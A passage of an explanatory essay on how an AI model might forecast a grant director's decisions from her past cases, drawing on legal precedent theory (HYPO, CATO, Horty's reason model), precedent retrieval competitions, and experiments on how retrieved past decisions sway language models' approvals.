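| Reason, in the director's words | "Same deadline for everyone" |
| What would have changed the decision | A cause outside the clinic's control |
| Source of the reason | Director's own note |
| Facts that emerged later | A flood had cut the clinic off |

The assistant should copy the facts from the application before she decides, which avoids the slant that worried Sójka and colleagues. The flood belongs on a separate line because she didn't know about it on Friday. If it appeared among the original facts, the assistant would conclude that she refuses flooded clinics. The fourth line has to come from her, and it is probably the most useful for a novel case because it describes a request she hasn't yet received. Where she gave no reason, the entry should stay blank. If the assistant used a zero instead, which in LePhilBench can mean either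 balance or silence, it would treat her as neutral about something she may never have considered.

The assistant needs the principal's original notes to investigate whether her stated reasons were her real ones. It should therefore store the notes and treat any profile as a temporary summary that it can rebuild when a better model is available or when old decisions turn out to deserve less weight.

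## Deciding which past cases are relevant

A village theatre asks the foundation to pay for a new roof. The assistant searches the director's 200 past decisions and finds that she refused a touring theatre company, approved a roof for a school, and refused a rural clinic that missed the deadline. The new request resembles the first because it comes from a theatre, the second because it is for a roof, and the third because the applicant is in the countryside. The assistant will forecast approval or refusal depending on which similarity it gives the most weight.

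*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a general version of this difficulty. Any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways and different in infinitely many others, so reasoning by analogy requires a standard for which similarities count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* adds that it is unclear why similarity should be a reason to treat two situations alike at all. For an assistant that only makes forecasts, similarity matters because a similar case is evidence of what the director will do. Judges need a better reason, since precedent is supposed to bind even a judge who thinks the earlier decision was wrong.

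### Topic, facts and authority

The touring company and the village theatre share a topic, so the old file is easy to find. But the director refused the company because it wanted three years of money in advance and she couldn't check on its progress. She wouldn't have that problem with the theatre, since anyone can inspect a roof. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how she would decide the theatre's request.

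A past decision's authority is separate from how closely its facts match the current case. If the foundation's board ruled last year that it would no longer pay for repairs, that ruling would settle the theatre's request even if the board had been discussing a swimming pool. Similarly, a lower court must follow a higher court's ruling on a point of law even when another lower court has decided a case with closer facts.

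Tests of language models often combine relevance by topic, by shared facts and by authority. *Thomson* (2026) describes a test in which a model must pick the precedents a Canadian court is likely to cite, weighing legal principles, subject matter, facts, reasoning and precedential value. In *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a model receives cases that a search has already found and must separate the leading authorities from those that are only superficially similar. The assistant should keep the three kinds of relevance apart, because topic helps it find files, shared facts help it forecast, and authority can override both.

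### HYPO: which facts help which side

Researchers in artificial intelligence and law began working on the second kind of relevance in the 1980s. Ashley and Rissland's *Compare and Contrast* (1987) describes HYPO, a program that generated arguments about trade secrets, and demonstrates it on a dispute based on a real one. Crown Industries had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and accused a competitor, Kawneer, of stealing its secrets. But Crown had already revealed details of the power pack to several outsiders.

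HYPO could not read case files, so a person entered the facts. It had a library of "dimensions", each describing one way of arguing a trade-secret case. A dimension specified when the argument applied and which facts made it stronger or weaker. On the disclosure dimension, for example, the more outsiders the plaintiff (the party that sues) has told the secret to, the weaker its case.

The program first listed the dimensions that applied to the new dispute, along with near misses, for which only some of the conditions held. It then arranged the past cases by the dimensions they shared with the dispute. The closest cases were the "most on point", and HYPO used them to build an argument in three moves:

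1. For Kawneer, it cited *Midland-Ross*, in which the plaintiff had disclosed its secrets to outsiders and lost.
2. For Crown, it replied that the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders and Crown only a few. It added that the plaintiff in *Data General* had told 6,000 and still won.
3. For Kawneer again, it answered that the outsiders in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret, and Crown's had not.

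HYPO could also change the facts to see how the analysis would change. For example, if the outsiders in Crown's case had promised confidentiality, *Data General* would have become the closest precedent and Crown's position would have been much stronger.

The court in the real dispute also relied on *Midland-Ross*. One match doesn't prove much, but the method has an advantage over comparing topics. Every case in HYPO's collection was about trade secrets, yet the program could separate the cases that helped Crown from those that helped Kawneer. This worked only because lawyers had specified which facts mattered. HYPO produced the best arguments for each side but didn't choose a winner.

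### CATO: why a difference matters

Vincent Aleven's CATO, a 1990s successor to HYPO, helped law students practise arguing from cases. It replaced HYPO's scales with factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26. For instance, the plaintiff's case is stronger if they took security measures, and the defendant's is stronger if anyone could have learned the trade secret by taking the product apart.

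Factors can be used to define which differences between cases weaken an analogy. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) turns CATO's approach into formal rules. A difference counts as a distinction if the side that won the precedent had a strength there that it lacks in the new case, or if the side that lost has a strength in the new case that it lacked in the precedent. An extra strength in the new case for the side that won the precedent doesn't count, because it makes the same result easier to justify.

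Some distinctions are still unimportant, and CATO's hierarchy helps identify them. In it, factors support broader concerns, which support legal issues. Suppose the director once approved a late request from a charity with audited accounts. A new applicant is also late and has no audited accounts, but a previous funder has written to say that the applicant spent its last grant properly. The first charity's accounts mattered because they showed that it could be trusted with money, and the letter shows the same about the applicant, so the applicant can play down the distinction between the two cases. Without the letter or other evidence of trustworthiness, someone arguing for refusal could emphasize the missing accounts.

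One factor can bear on several concerns, so someone may be able to play a distinction down on one concern and emphasize it on another. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues call a distinction significant only if someone can emphasize it on at least one concern and nobody can play it down on any. They also allow strong evidence to cancel weak evidence. If the funder's letter is only weak evidence that the applicant is trustworthy, and the applicant's unpaid debt to the foundation is strong evidence that they are not, the letter no longer counts.

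Language models were tested on 253 invented pairs of cases for each of three tasks, with four factors in each case. All the models found every distinction. When asked whether someone could emphasize a given distinction or play it down, the reasoning models were right 65% to 92% of the time. When asked for the complete list of significant distinctions, they were right only 11% to 34% of the time. These models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better. The results still suggest testing whether an assistant can tell which differences matter, because a model that lists differences perfectly can be poor at this.

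### The reason model

HYPO and CATO produce arguments about a precedent. The philosopher John Horty's reason model addresses the narrower question of when a past decision leaves only one consistent answer in a new case.

Suppose the director approved a request that was late but promised a strong benefit to the community, and gave the benefit as her reason. By doing so, she ranked the benefit above the lateness:

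{late} < {benefit}.

Let *R* be the set of factors the decision-maker gave as the reason for a decision, and *L* the set of all factors present on the losing side. The decision ranks *R*, and any larger set of winning-side factors that includes *R*, above *L* and every subset of *L*. A record is consistent if no two decisions in it rank the same two sets in opposite ways. A new decision is allowed only if it keeps the record consistent.

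Now two more late requests arrive, both with a strong community benefit. One also has co-funding from another charity, which favours approval. The other comes from an applicant with an unpaid debt, which favours refusal.

| New request | Ranking if she approves it for its benefit | Ranking if she refuses it for every factor against it | Consistent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late, strong benefit, co-funding | {late} < {benefit} | {benefit, co-funding} < {late} | Approve only |
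| Late, strong benefit, unpaid debt | {late, debt} < {benefit} | {benefit} < {late, debt} | Approve or refuse |

If she refused the co-funded request, she would be ranking lateness above the benefit and the co-funding together, and therefore above the benefit alone. That would contradict the first decision, so she must approve the request.

The first decision doesn't settle the request from the applicant in debt, because the principal has said only that the benefit outweighs lateness, not lateness and a debt together. If she refuses, she can distinguish the earlier case by pointing to the debt, but she can't give lateness alone as her reason.

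After she approves the co-funded request, a third decision settles the matter. Another applicant applies on time and offers a strong community benefit but has an unpaid debt, and she refuses because of the debt. This adds {benefit} < {debt}, and the ranking becomes

{late} < {benefit} < {debt}.

She must now refuse the late applicant in debt, because approving would rank the benefit above both problems together, and therefore above the debt alone, which contradicts the third decision. The model only compares factors on opposite sides, so the ranking doesn't mean that she considers a debt worse than lateness, since both count against an applicant. If an applicant with a debt also brought co-funding, that new factor would let her consistently decide either way.

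Lawyers more often describe distinguishing as adding an exception to a rule. The director's first decision suggests the rule "approve late requests with a strong community benefit", and she could add "unless the applicant has an unpaid debt" when she refuses a later request. On this account she may only narrow the rule, and the new version must still produce the same result in the first case. Horty showed that the two accounts are equivalent.

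### What the reason adds, and what it leaves open

The director's written reason affects which later cases her decision covers. Suppose the first applicant also had excellent accounts. If the director's note mentions only the community benefit, her decision ranks the benefit alone above lateness, and it covers later applicants whose accounts are poor or missing. If she left no note, a careful assistant should assume that she needed both the benefit and the accounts. This assumption follows Horty's result model. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that, in this model, a new case must follow a precedent if it has at least the factors that supported the winner and no additional factors against that side.

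*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) points out that CATO's 26 factors allow 2²⁶, or about 67 million, different descriptions of a case, so one can nearly always find a factor that distinguishes a new case from a precedent. Recorded reasons help, but breaking the dispute into issues and applying precedents to each one helps more. The paper estimates that fewer than 150 precedents could then settle every issue in its model of trade-secret law.

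The foundation could do the same on a smaller scale. Ten factors allow 1,024 descriptions, far more than its 200 decisions could cover. If four of the factors concern the applicant's reliability, three the benefit and three the fairness of the process, describing each issue separately takes only 16 + 8 + 8 = 32 descriptions. The assistant would also need to know how the director combines the three findings. Grant applications suit this approach because applicants all fill in the same form, which makes most of the factors easy to identify.

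Scholars disagree about whether findings at these intermediate levels should bind later decisions. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon argues that they should play no part in precedential constraint. Canavotto and Horty take the opposite side in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*. For the director, the question would be whether finding one applicant unreliable because of a debt commits her to finding the next applicant in debt unreliable, or whether only her final approvals and refusals bind her.

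In her actual record, she refused the rural clinic, which applied two days late but offered a strong community benefit, with the note "Same deadline for everyone". That decision ranks lateness above the benefit, which contradicts the first decision in the example above. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* deals with such conflicts by adding the dates of decisions and the relations between courts to the model. The assistant could similarly give priority to her later decision, or to a ruling by the board.

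But there may be no conflict. If the request she approved was an hour late and the clinic's was two days late, she may think a strong benefit excuses the first delay but not the second. HYPO's scales could represent this, unlike a factor that is simply present or absent. Or the refusal may have been a mistake that she would correct after learning about the flood. The assistant shouldn't choose an explanation just because it makes the record consistent.

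The director also has no duty to follow her own precedents. A model's output that she "must" approve a request means only that refusing would be inconsistent with her past decisions. How well this predicts her decision depends on how consistent she is, and the only way to find out is to test the model's forecasts on later decisions.

### From factors to values

The reason model can't rank a factor that has never appeared in the record. In 2003, Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor proposed connecting each factor to a value, meaning a social good that is promoted by deciding for the side the factor supports. For example, a plaintiff's security measures are a reason to rule for the plaintiff because such rulings encourage people to protect their secrets. A precedent that ranks one set of factors above another then also ranks the values behind them.

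Suppose the assistant connects community benefit to the value of access to services, and lateness to equal treatment of applicants. The director's approval of the late request then suggests that she ranks access above equal treatment, at least in cases like that one. Now a village asks for a bus to the nearest hospital but uses the wrong form. Neither hospital transport nor a wrong form has come up before. If the bus promotes access and the rule about forms protects equal treatment, the same ranking predicts approval.

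This lets the assistant make a prediction about a new case, but the prediction depends on the judgment of whoever connected the factors to the values. If the deadline exists because the staff need time to read the applications, she ranked access above convenience, and her decision is little evidence of how she ranks equal treatment. The degree to which a value is at stake also matters. She might accept the wrong form for the sake of a hospital bus but refuse to let an applicant see its competitors' bids, even though both involve equal treatment. Later work therefore added weights and thresholds, which require more evidence to estimate than a simple ranking.

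### How well factor methods predict decisions

In 2003, Stefanie Brüninghaus and Kevin Ashley used the factor approach to build a forecasting program, Issue-Based Prediction. It divided a trade-secret dispute into issues and checked which side the factors favoured on each. When all the factors on an issue favoured one side, the program predicted that side would win it. When they were mixed, it looked for past cases with the same factors and tried to explain away any that disagreed with the rest. It predicted about 91% of 186 cases correctly. Matthias Grabmair's later system learned numerical weights for how strongly decisions promoted or harmed particular values, and it predicted about 79% of 121 trade-secret cases correctly.

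Plaintiffs won roughly three in five cases in both collections, so a forecaster who always predicted a win for the plaintiff would be wrong in about two in five. Compared with that forecaster, Issue-Based Prediction cut errors by more than three-quarters, and Grabmair's system cut them by nearly half. Stiglitz's model cut the baseline's errors on Supreme Court votes by 26%.

The comparison makes the factor systems look better than they are. They predicted each case from all the others, including later ones, while Stiglitz tested his model on a later term. People had also identified the factors by reading the courts' opinions, where the facts may be slanted, as they may be in the tribunal judgments that Sójka and colleagues used. The two systems show that factors can account for most decisions in one well-studied area of law once someone has identified the factors, but finding them in a new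 file before anyone has decided the case is a separate task.

Language models may be able to do much of that task. Zhang and Ashley tested whether simple classifiers could detect each of CATO's 26 factors from the internal activity of three small models as they read short invented passages. The classifiers detected every factor almost perfectly, but a classifier that used only words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the passages were probably easy. Real files are longer, contain many factors at once, and seldom state them so directly.

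### Finding precedents in a large collection

Someone who has thousands of cases and no list of factors needs another way to decide which cases are relevant. The usual method is to treat the cases that the court cited as the relevant ones. The annual Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment (COLIEE) gives each system a Canadian case with its citations removed and asks it to find the cases that the court cited. The 2026 collection had 9,556 documents, according to *ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1* (2026).

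The competition scores systems by F1, which compares the cases a system returns with those the court cited. If the court cited four cases and a system returns five, two of them correct, its F1 is (2 × 2) / (5 + 4), or 0.44.

*NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026) reports that the best system in 2025 scored 0.335. If its lists had been as long as the courts' own, about one in three of the cases on them would have been correct. The system began with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. This step placed 76% to 85% of the cited cases among the top 100 to 200 candidates. Choosing from that shortlist was harder, and the system combined several measures of similarity to do it.

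The runner-up also used the links between cases, on the theory that cases connected to the same precedents are probably relevant to each other. It scored 0.296. The two systems differed in too many ways to show whether links or text are more useful. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) reports that a system that ranked cases using 34 features scored 0.314 and placed 11th of 54 in the 2026 competition. Small differences between methods deserve some suspicion, since *ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1* found that four of its own results reversed when the researchers corrected their testing procedure.

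Citations are also an imperfect standard of relevance. Courts cite some cases for routine points of procedure and overlook others that the lawyers never mentioned, so a system can be marked down for finding an excellent precedent that the judge missed. The CLERC collection, which draws on 1.84 million US federal case documents, is used for a more specific task. *DALDALL* (2026) explains that systems must find precedents that support a particular passage of legal analysis, rather than the opinion as a whole. A long opinion may cite one case on deadlines and another on damages, and neither has to resemble the overall dispute.

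The foundation could skip the easy half of the task, narrowing down the past cases, because a shortlist of 200 would contain the director's entire record and a current language model could read all of it at once. The assistant would still have to decide how much weight each decision deserves. It can't simply leave this to the model, because *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that a retrieved case's facts and its recorded decision can influence a model in opposite directions. The director could make the job easier by noting which earlier decisions she had in mind, such as "same as the school roof". After a year, these notes would give the foundation a small citation network of its own.

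### Whether lawyers agree on relevance

The best system of 2025 scored 0.335, which is hard to judge without knowing how well a second lawyer would do. Suppose two lawyers each choose the five most relevant precedents for a case and agree on two of them. The second lawyer would then score an F1 of 0.4 against the first lawyer's list. If that much agreement were typical, the system would be close to human performance, but if lawyers usually agreed on four of the five, it would be far behind.

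We have little direct evidence on which of these is nearer the truth, partly because researchers who use citations as the standard don't need to ask lawyers. Evidence on related questions suggests that agreement depends heavily on what people have to judge. When Zhang and Ashley had 220 of their passages checked by hand, the human and machine labels for the factors matched in 217. The trained annotators who described justices' legal outlooks for LePhilBench agreed only 69% of the time. Agreement on which precedents are relevant probably falls between the two, since choosing them involves both noticing facts and deciding which ones matter.

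Judges who agree on which past cases are relevant can still disagree about how much weight to give them. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 abortion case, all the justices knew which precedents were at stake. The majority wrote that following precedent was a norm but not an "inexorable command", and the dissenters accused the majority of abandoning the principle altogether.

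The foundation could measure agreement with little effort. For each of twenty old requests, the director, her deputy and the assistant would independently pick the five most relevant past decisions. If the deputy's lists score 0.4 for agreement with the director's and the assistant's score 0.35, the assistant is nearly as good as a close colleague at identifying what the director finds relevant. Where the director and the deputy disagree, the assistant should follow the director, because it is trying to reproduce her sense of relevance and not a general one.

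### Analogy or principle

The factor methods all require an existing list of relevant features. Legal philosophers disagree about where this list should come from, and Caputo compares Sunstein's answer with Ronald Dworkin's.

In Sunstein's account, lawyers begin with particular cases and form low-level principles to explain them. They test those principles on other cases and revise them as needed, without having to agree on a deeper theory. One trustee might support repairing the school roof because children deserve good buildings, and another because repairs are cheaper than replacement. They can still agree that the foundation should repair buildings that a village uses every week. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and he thinks it allows people with different values to live under the same law.

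Dworkin thought that whether two cases are alike depends on principle from the start. His ideal judge sets out possible interpretations of the precedents before reading them. The judge discards any that don't fit the past decisions well enough or that state no principle of justice. If several remain, the judge chooses the one that shows the community's law in its best moral light.

An assistant that followed Sunstein would naturally compare the theatre's roof with the school roof, because both requests are for repairs to a building in regular use. One that followed Dworkin would instead look for a principle behind the director's whole record. Her 200 decisions might fit both "pay for what a village cannot pay for itself", which would favour the theatre, and "basic services come before the arts", which would count against it.

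Dworkin thinks a judge's last step should be to choose the morally best interpretation. If an assistant did this by its own standards, it would replace the director's values with its own. It would instead have to ask which principle she would consider best, which returns it to the original problem of inferring her values from her record.

Sunstein's method also has a weakness, because if analogy needs a standard of relevance and the cases don't supply one, it has to come from somewhere else. Sunstein replied that broad principles can constrain judges even less. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision that allowed states to sterilize people against their will. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes drew analogies there, but Sunstein argues that he was reasoning from a very general idea of public welfare, which he never tested against narrower principles that could also explain the earlier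 cases. By 2001, though, Sunstein agreed with Dworkin that analogy needs principles to identify the relevant similarities. Dworkin conceded that judges balance their principles partly by instinct, and that people can write down only rules of thumb for doing so.

Caputo sees the same division in two methods of training AI systems. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, trains a model on feedback from another model that applies written principles. This resembles Dworkin's approach, but the model has to supply the meaning of a principle such as "do what is good for humanity" from its training text. A team at the University of Washington works from cases instead. They collected legal questions from an online forum and asked experts which facts would change the right response, such as whether the users were children. A language model then varied those facts to produce new cases, and members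 of the public judged responses to them.

Caputo objects to the second method because experts choose which facts to vary. The resulting collection may show clearly how people think about age but nothing about a consideration the experts overlooked, so nobody can predict how a model will extend the cases to that consideration. Caputo recommends combining the methods. People would choose principles, a model would generate difficult cases under each one, and people's decisions in those cases would give the principles a more definite meaning. Caputo says this proposal still needs experiments.

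This should be easier to try with one principal than with a whole society, because there are no disagreements between people to settle. The assistant could write down the two principles that fit the director's record and invent a request that separates them, such as one from a well-funded village that wants help with its clinic. The principle "pay for what a village cannot pay for itself" implies refusal, while "basic services come before the arts" gives no reason to refuse. The assistant would learn more from her answer than from another ten requests on which the principles agree. But like the patients who told researchers what they would want in an imagined illness, she might decide differently if the request were real.

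## Using past decisions to make a language model decide as a person would

The foundation's assistant has to use the relevant past decisions to decide a new request. The usual design, called retrieval-augmented generation, involves no training. A program searches the record for similar cases, copies a few into a language model's prompt beside the written rules and the new request, and asks the model to approve or refuse. This takes little computing, and the assistant can use a decision the director makes on Monday to decide a request on Tuesday, whereas Stiglitz's model would need more training to learn from a new vote.

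The search often uses embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the program can retrieve the cases whose lists are closest to the new request's. This closeness depends heavily on topic and wording, so the model must still work out which of the retrieved cases matter.

### Precedents against written rules

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether past decisions are a better guide than rules. Three of their five groups were Reddit communities, about the coronavirus, games, and judging strangers' personal disputes, where the task was to decide whether to keep or remove a comment. The other two groups had rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Both had seen toxic posts before, and one had also been the target of them.

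For each new comment or post, a program retrieved 15 past ones with their decisions. The decision-maker marked each past one as a precedent or not applicable, and the marked precedents determined the result. For comparison, the decision-maker read the group's written guidelines and decided directly. Chen and Zhang tested both methods with people (35 Reddit users and 60 paid raters) and with language models. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the precedents added over the guidelines.

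| Group | Gain over rules, people | Gain over rules, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Personal disputes community | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The gains for the personal disputes community could easily be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators don't remove doubtful comments, which would leave less for the precedents to clarify.

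In four of the five groups, the precedents produced a detectable improvement only when they were binding. After marking the precedents, the human participants also gave a decision of their own, which the marked cases did not constrain. In those four groups, these free decisions were not detectably better than decisions made from the rules. In the personal disputes community, however, the free decisions beat the rules by 20 points. Many participants had apparently found the right precedents and then decided against them.

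This matters for the foundation because the usual design lets the model decide freely after reading the cases. Chen and Zhang couldn't test that version with a language model because the precedents would not all fit in its prompt. They gave the model one past case at a time, along with that case's decision, so it may sometimes have settled on an answer first and then accepted the cases that agreed.

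They also shuffled the cases before dividing them, so some precedents may have come after the decisions they helped predict. A community's moderation habits average over many people, so they may be easier to learn than one director's.

In most groups, accuracy levelled off somewhere between three and ten retrieved cases, though it was erratic with only one or three. Nobody can know in advance where accuracy will level off, so an assistant should probably retrieve a few more cases than it seems to need.

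### Changing the decision and keeping the facts

A model could respond to either the facts of a retrieved case or its recorded decision. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed one while holding the other fixed.

One of their requests concerns Steam, an online shop for computer games. A customer wants a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update has removed the cooperative mode that the shop had advertised. The policy, as Yao and colleagues paraphrase it, guarantees a refund if the customer asks within 14 days of purchase and has played for under two hours. Staff review other requests and may still approve them, so this one could go either way. The model they mainly used, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved it in one of six attempts when it saw no past cases.

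The researchers then added three past cases, each with the same complaint but a weaker claim. One customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, another was banned from the game, and the third had bought it 200 days earlier and played for 120 hours. When the researchers marked all three cases as refused, the model approved the new request in none of six attempts. When they marked the cases as approved instead, changing three words in the prompt, it approved the request all six times, and in one response it justified this by pointing to similar past cases.

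The full experiment used 65 requests under nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, eBay and the US tax authority. All were borderline, meaning that DeepSeek had approved each one in one to three of its four trial runs. Each request came with six near-copies that differed in a few details. Three had facts that supported approval, and three had facts that supported refusal. The table gives the percentage of decisions that were approvals.

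| Recorded decisions on the three past cases | Their facts support approval | Their facts support refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All approved | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| Not shown | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| All refused | 5.6 | 28.7 |

With no past cases at all, DeepSeek approved 55.1%.

Switching the past decisions from refused to approved raised approval by 38.5 points in the first column and 44.9 in the second, an average of 41.7. The facts had the opposite effect. With the decisions hidden, approval was 26.2 points lower after past cases that deserved approval than after past cases that deserved refusal. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, showed the same pattern on the same requests, with effects of 32.7 points for the decisions and −21.0 for the facts.

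A careful reader of precedent would produce much of this table. The cases in the first column are stronger than the new request, and those in the second are weaker. A refund desk that refused three stronger requests will almost certainly refuse this one, and a desk that granted three weaker ones will probably grant it. Horty's reason model works in much the same way. So if the recorded decisions are genuine, the extremes of 5.6% and 73.6% don't suggest that the language model is too easily swayed by past decisions.

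The model's behaviour in the middle row is harder to justify. When the decisions are hidden, the past cases don't show how the desk treats anyone, yet approval still depends heavily on which cases the model sees. The model may be comparing the request with those cases, so that three hours of play looks like too much next to three customers who played for less than two.

Even when past approvals were recorded correctly, showing them to the model gave an approval rate of 44.1%, about 11 points lower than showing it no cases. An assistant that retrieved the director's clearest approvals as a guide to a borderline request might therefore become less likely to approve it.

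### Whether the effect of the facts is a mistake

Comparing a request with stronger cases could help the model notice that the request lacks something the rules require. If so, approval should fall mostly for requests that deserve refusal. Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests from the written policies and agree on an answer. The facts lowered approval by 24.6 points where the people would approve and by 23.3 where they would refuse. With about 20 requests in each group, the true difference between the two drops could be more than 20 points in either direction. But the drop on requests that people would approve is clear enough by itself, and it moves the model away from the human answer.

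Two explanations remain. The model may be giving weight to a real difference, such as the extra hour of play, whether or not the rules make it decisive. Or strong past cases may raise the standard for everything, as a competent applicant looks worse when interviewed after three brilliant ones. Telling these explanations apart would require strong past cases that reveal nothing missing from the new request, and the experiment had few of these.

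Near-copies are also rare outside experiments. In a further test, the researchers replaced each request's near-copies with those of a different request under the same policy:

| Effect on approval, in percentage points | Near-copies of the request | Near-copies of another request |
|---|---|---|
| Switching recorded decisions to approved | +42.7 | +9.0 |
| Facts that support approval instead of refusal | −29.0 | −22.3 |

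When the cases were less alike, the past decisions had less effect on the model, which is reasonable, but the facts of those cases had almost as much effect as before. A director's 200 past decisions are unlikely to include three near-copies of a novel request, so her assistant's situation will usually resemble the right-hand column. There, the facts of the past cases moved the model more than the decisions did, even though those facts give no information about her.

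Switching the recorded decisions from other requests also had almost no effect on the 44 cases that the model was already set to refuse, changing approval by −0.3 points. This is reassuring if the rules are clear and the director follows them. But if she is regularly more generous than her written rules, an assistant may keep refusing requests that the rules exclude, even after retrieving a handful of her approvals.

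None of the models was the strongest available in late 2026, and more capable ones may be steadier. Letting DeepSeek reason at length before answering reduced the effect of the past decisions from 55.1 points to 37.5 on a separate set of invented policies. It also lowered the model's approval rate without past cases from 54% to 25%, so part of the reduction may just reflect a lower starting point.

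Past cases can also help a model reach the correct answer. On 24 invented cases that needed one step of arithmetic, such as counting days across the end of a month, DeepSeek was right 80% of the time with no examples and 94% of the time with three correctly decided examples. With three wrongly decided examples it was right 81% of the time, about the same as with no examples. The sample is too small to be sure that the correct examples helped.

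### When the stored decisions are wrong

Any long record of decisions contains errors. Someone ticks the wrong box, or the director refuses a clinic on a Friday that she would have approved on Monday. Because recorded decisions strongly influence borderline cases, Yao and colleagues tried a safeguard. Before showing the model a past case, they had a second model decide it again from its facts and the written policy, without seeing the recorded decision. They then replaced the recorded decision with the second model's.

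The researchers built a store of 468 cases, reversed a quarter of its decisions at random, and measured how far decisions on 34 borderline requests moved in the direction of the errors. With the stored decisions shown as they were, the shift was 15.7 points. The researchers had planned to count the safeguard as a success if it removed at least 70% of this shift. Four versions of the safeguard removed an estimated 31% to 50%, and none of those reductions was clearly distinguishable from zero. The checking model also made mistakes, which moved later decisions just as the planted errors had.

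That measure counts the checker's own errors as well as the ones it failed to remove. The researchers afterwards added a second analysis that counted only movement towards the planted errors. In that analysis, the unchecked store moved decisions by 18.3 points, and the checked versions moved them by between −2.0 and 5.9. When the planted errors were concentrated in the cases the search was most likely to retrieve, the unchecked store moved decisions by 40.2 points and the checked versions by 4.9 to 9.8. Hiding the stored decisions worked about as well as checking them when the errors were random, but not when they were concentrated.

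This is a promising fix for a refund desk with a fixed policy, but it could do harm in an assistant that is supposed to decide as the director would. The checking model has information about the rules but not about the director. Where she departed from the rules for a good reason, it would record an error and substitute the decision the rules prescribe. The assistant would gradually stop making the exceptions she would make. The foundation could instead use the same check to list past decisions that look odd, and let her say which of them were mistakes.

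### Following the rules more closely than judges do

An older experiment raises the same worry about departures from the rules. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. Sympathy was legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same materials to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. The judges showed the reverse pattern, while law students in the same experiment behaved much like the model.

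Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model into deciding as judges do. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This account comes from *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that another language model drafted and Posner and Saran edited.

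GPT-4o is long out of date, but later results are similar. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture Posner gave in April 2026 on the GPT-4o experiment and others. In one, human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made errors of fact or law, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

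A model that follows the rules suits someone who wants them applied, but it will wrongly forecast human judges' decisions whenever they depart from the rules. Posner attributes this to models learning from the "official story" of law, the reasons that judges publish, which leave out much of what moves them. If so, an assistant that relied on the director's written reasons would also miss some of her motives. For example, if she approved a grant because the applicant's letter upset her, she probably wouldn't write that in the file.

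Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, measured this tendency on real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each of 256 cases, lawyers wrote up the judgment the court had reached and two defective alternatives. One applied the statute rigidly and ignored the circumstances, and the other argued from the story of the case without a sound legal basis. The researchers then asked which of the three a model's own outcome was closest to. Their measure of direction is

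(rigid misses − ungrounded misses) / all misses,

which is +1 if every miss is too rigid and −1 if every miss lacks a legal basis.

GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's judgment in 120 of the 128 test cases. Seven of its eight misses were too rigid and one was ungrounded, for a score of (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75. Across four commercial models, 39 of the 53 misses were too rigid. Across three models with downloadable weights, 125 of the 185 misses were ungrounded.

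Much has changed since GPT-4o. The commercial models now reach the court's outcome in most cases, even where the circumstances matter, but when they fail they still tend to fall back on the statute's default. The cases had all been concluded, with recordings or footage already public, so the models may have recognized some of them. The difference in task could also explain part of the change. Criminal courts are supposed to weigh circumstances when they pass sentence, whereas sympathy was meant to be irrelevant to the war crimes appeal in Posner and Saran's experiment.

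Tu and colleagues also found that lessons from past cases could correct the rigidity. They built a system around one of the weaker models and gave it short lessons, drawn from other cases, about what courts had done in comparable circumstances. The complete system, which also checked each element of the offence separately, raised the share of outcomes closest to the court's from 55% to 85%. When the researchers removed the lessons about circumstances, its errors shifted back towards the statutory default. For the foundation, this suggests including past cases in which the director decided against her own rules.

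### People who are not judges

Few principals leave a record of decisions like a justice's. An assistant might rely instead on a description of its principal, such as a 60-year-old woman who lives in the countryside and votes conservative. Such a description is the equivalent of an ideology score, and it works poorly for jurors. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell tested whether models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini could reproduce jurors' reasoning from the facts of a case and the jurors' demographic characteristics, and concluded that the models could not.

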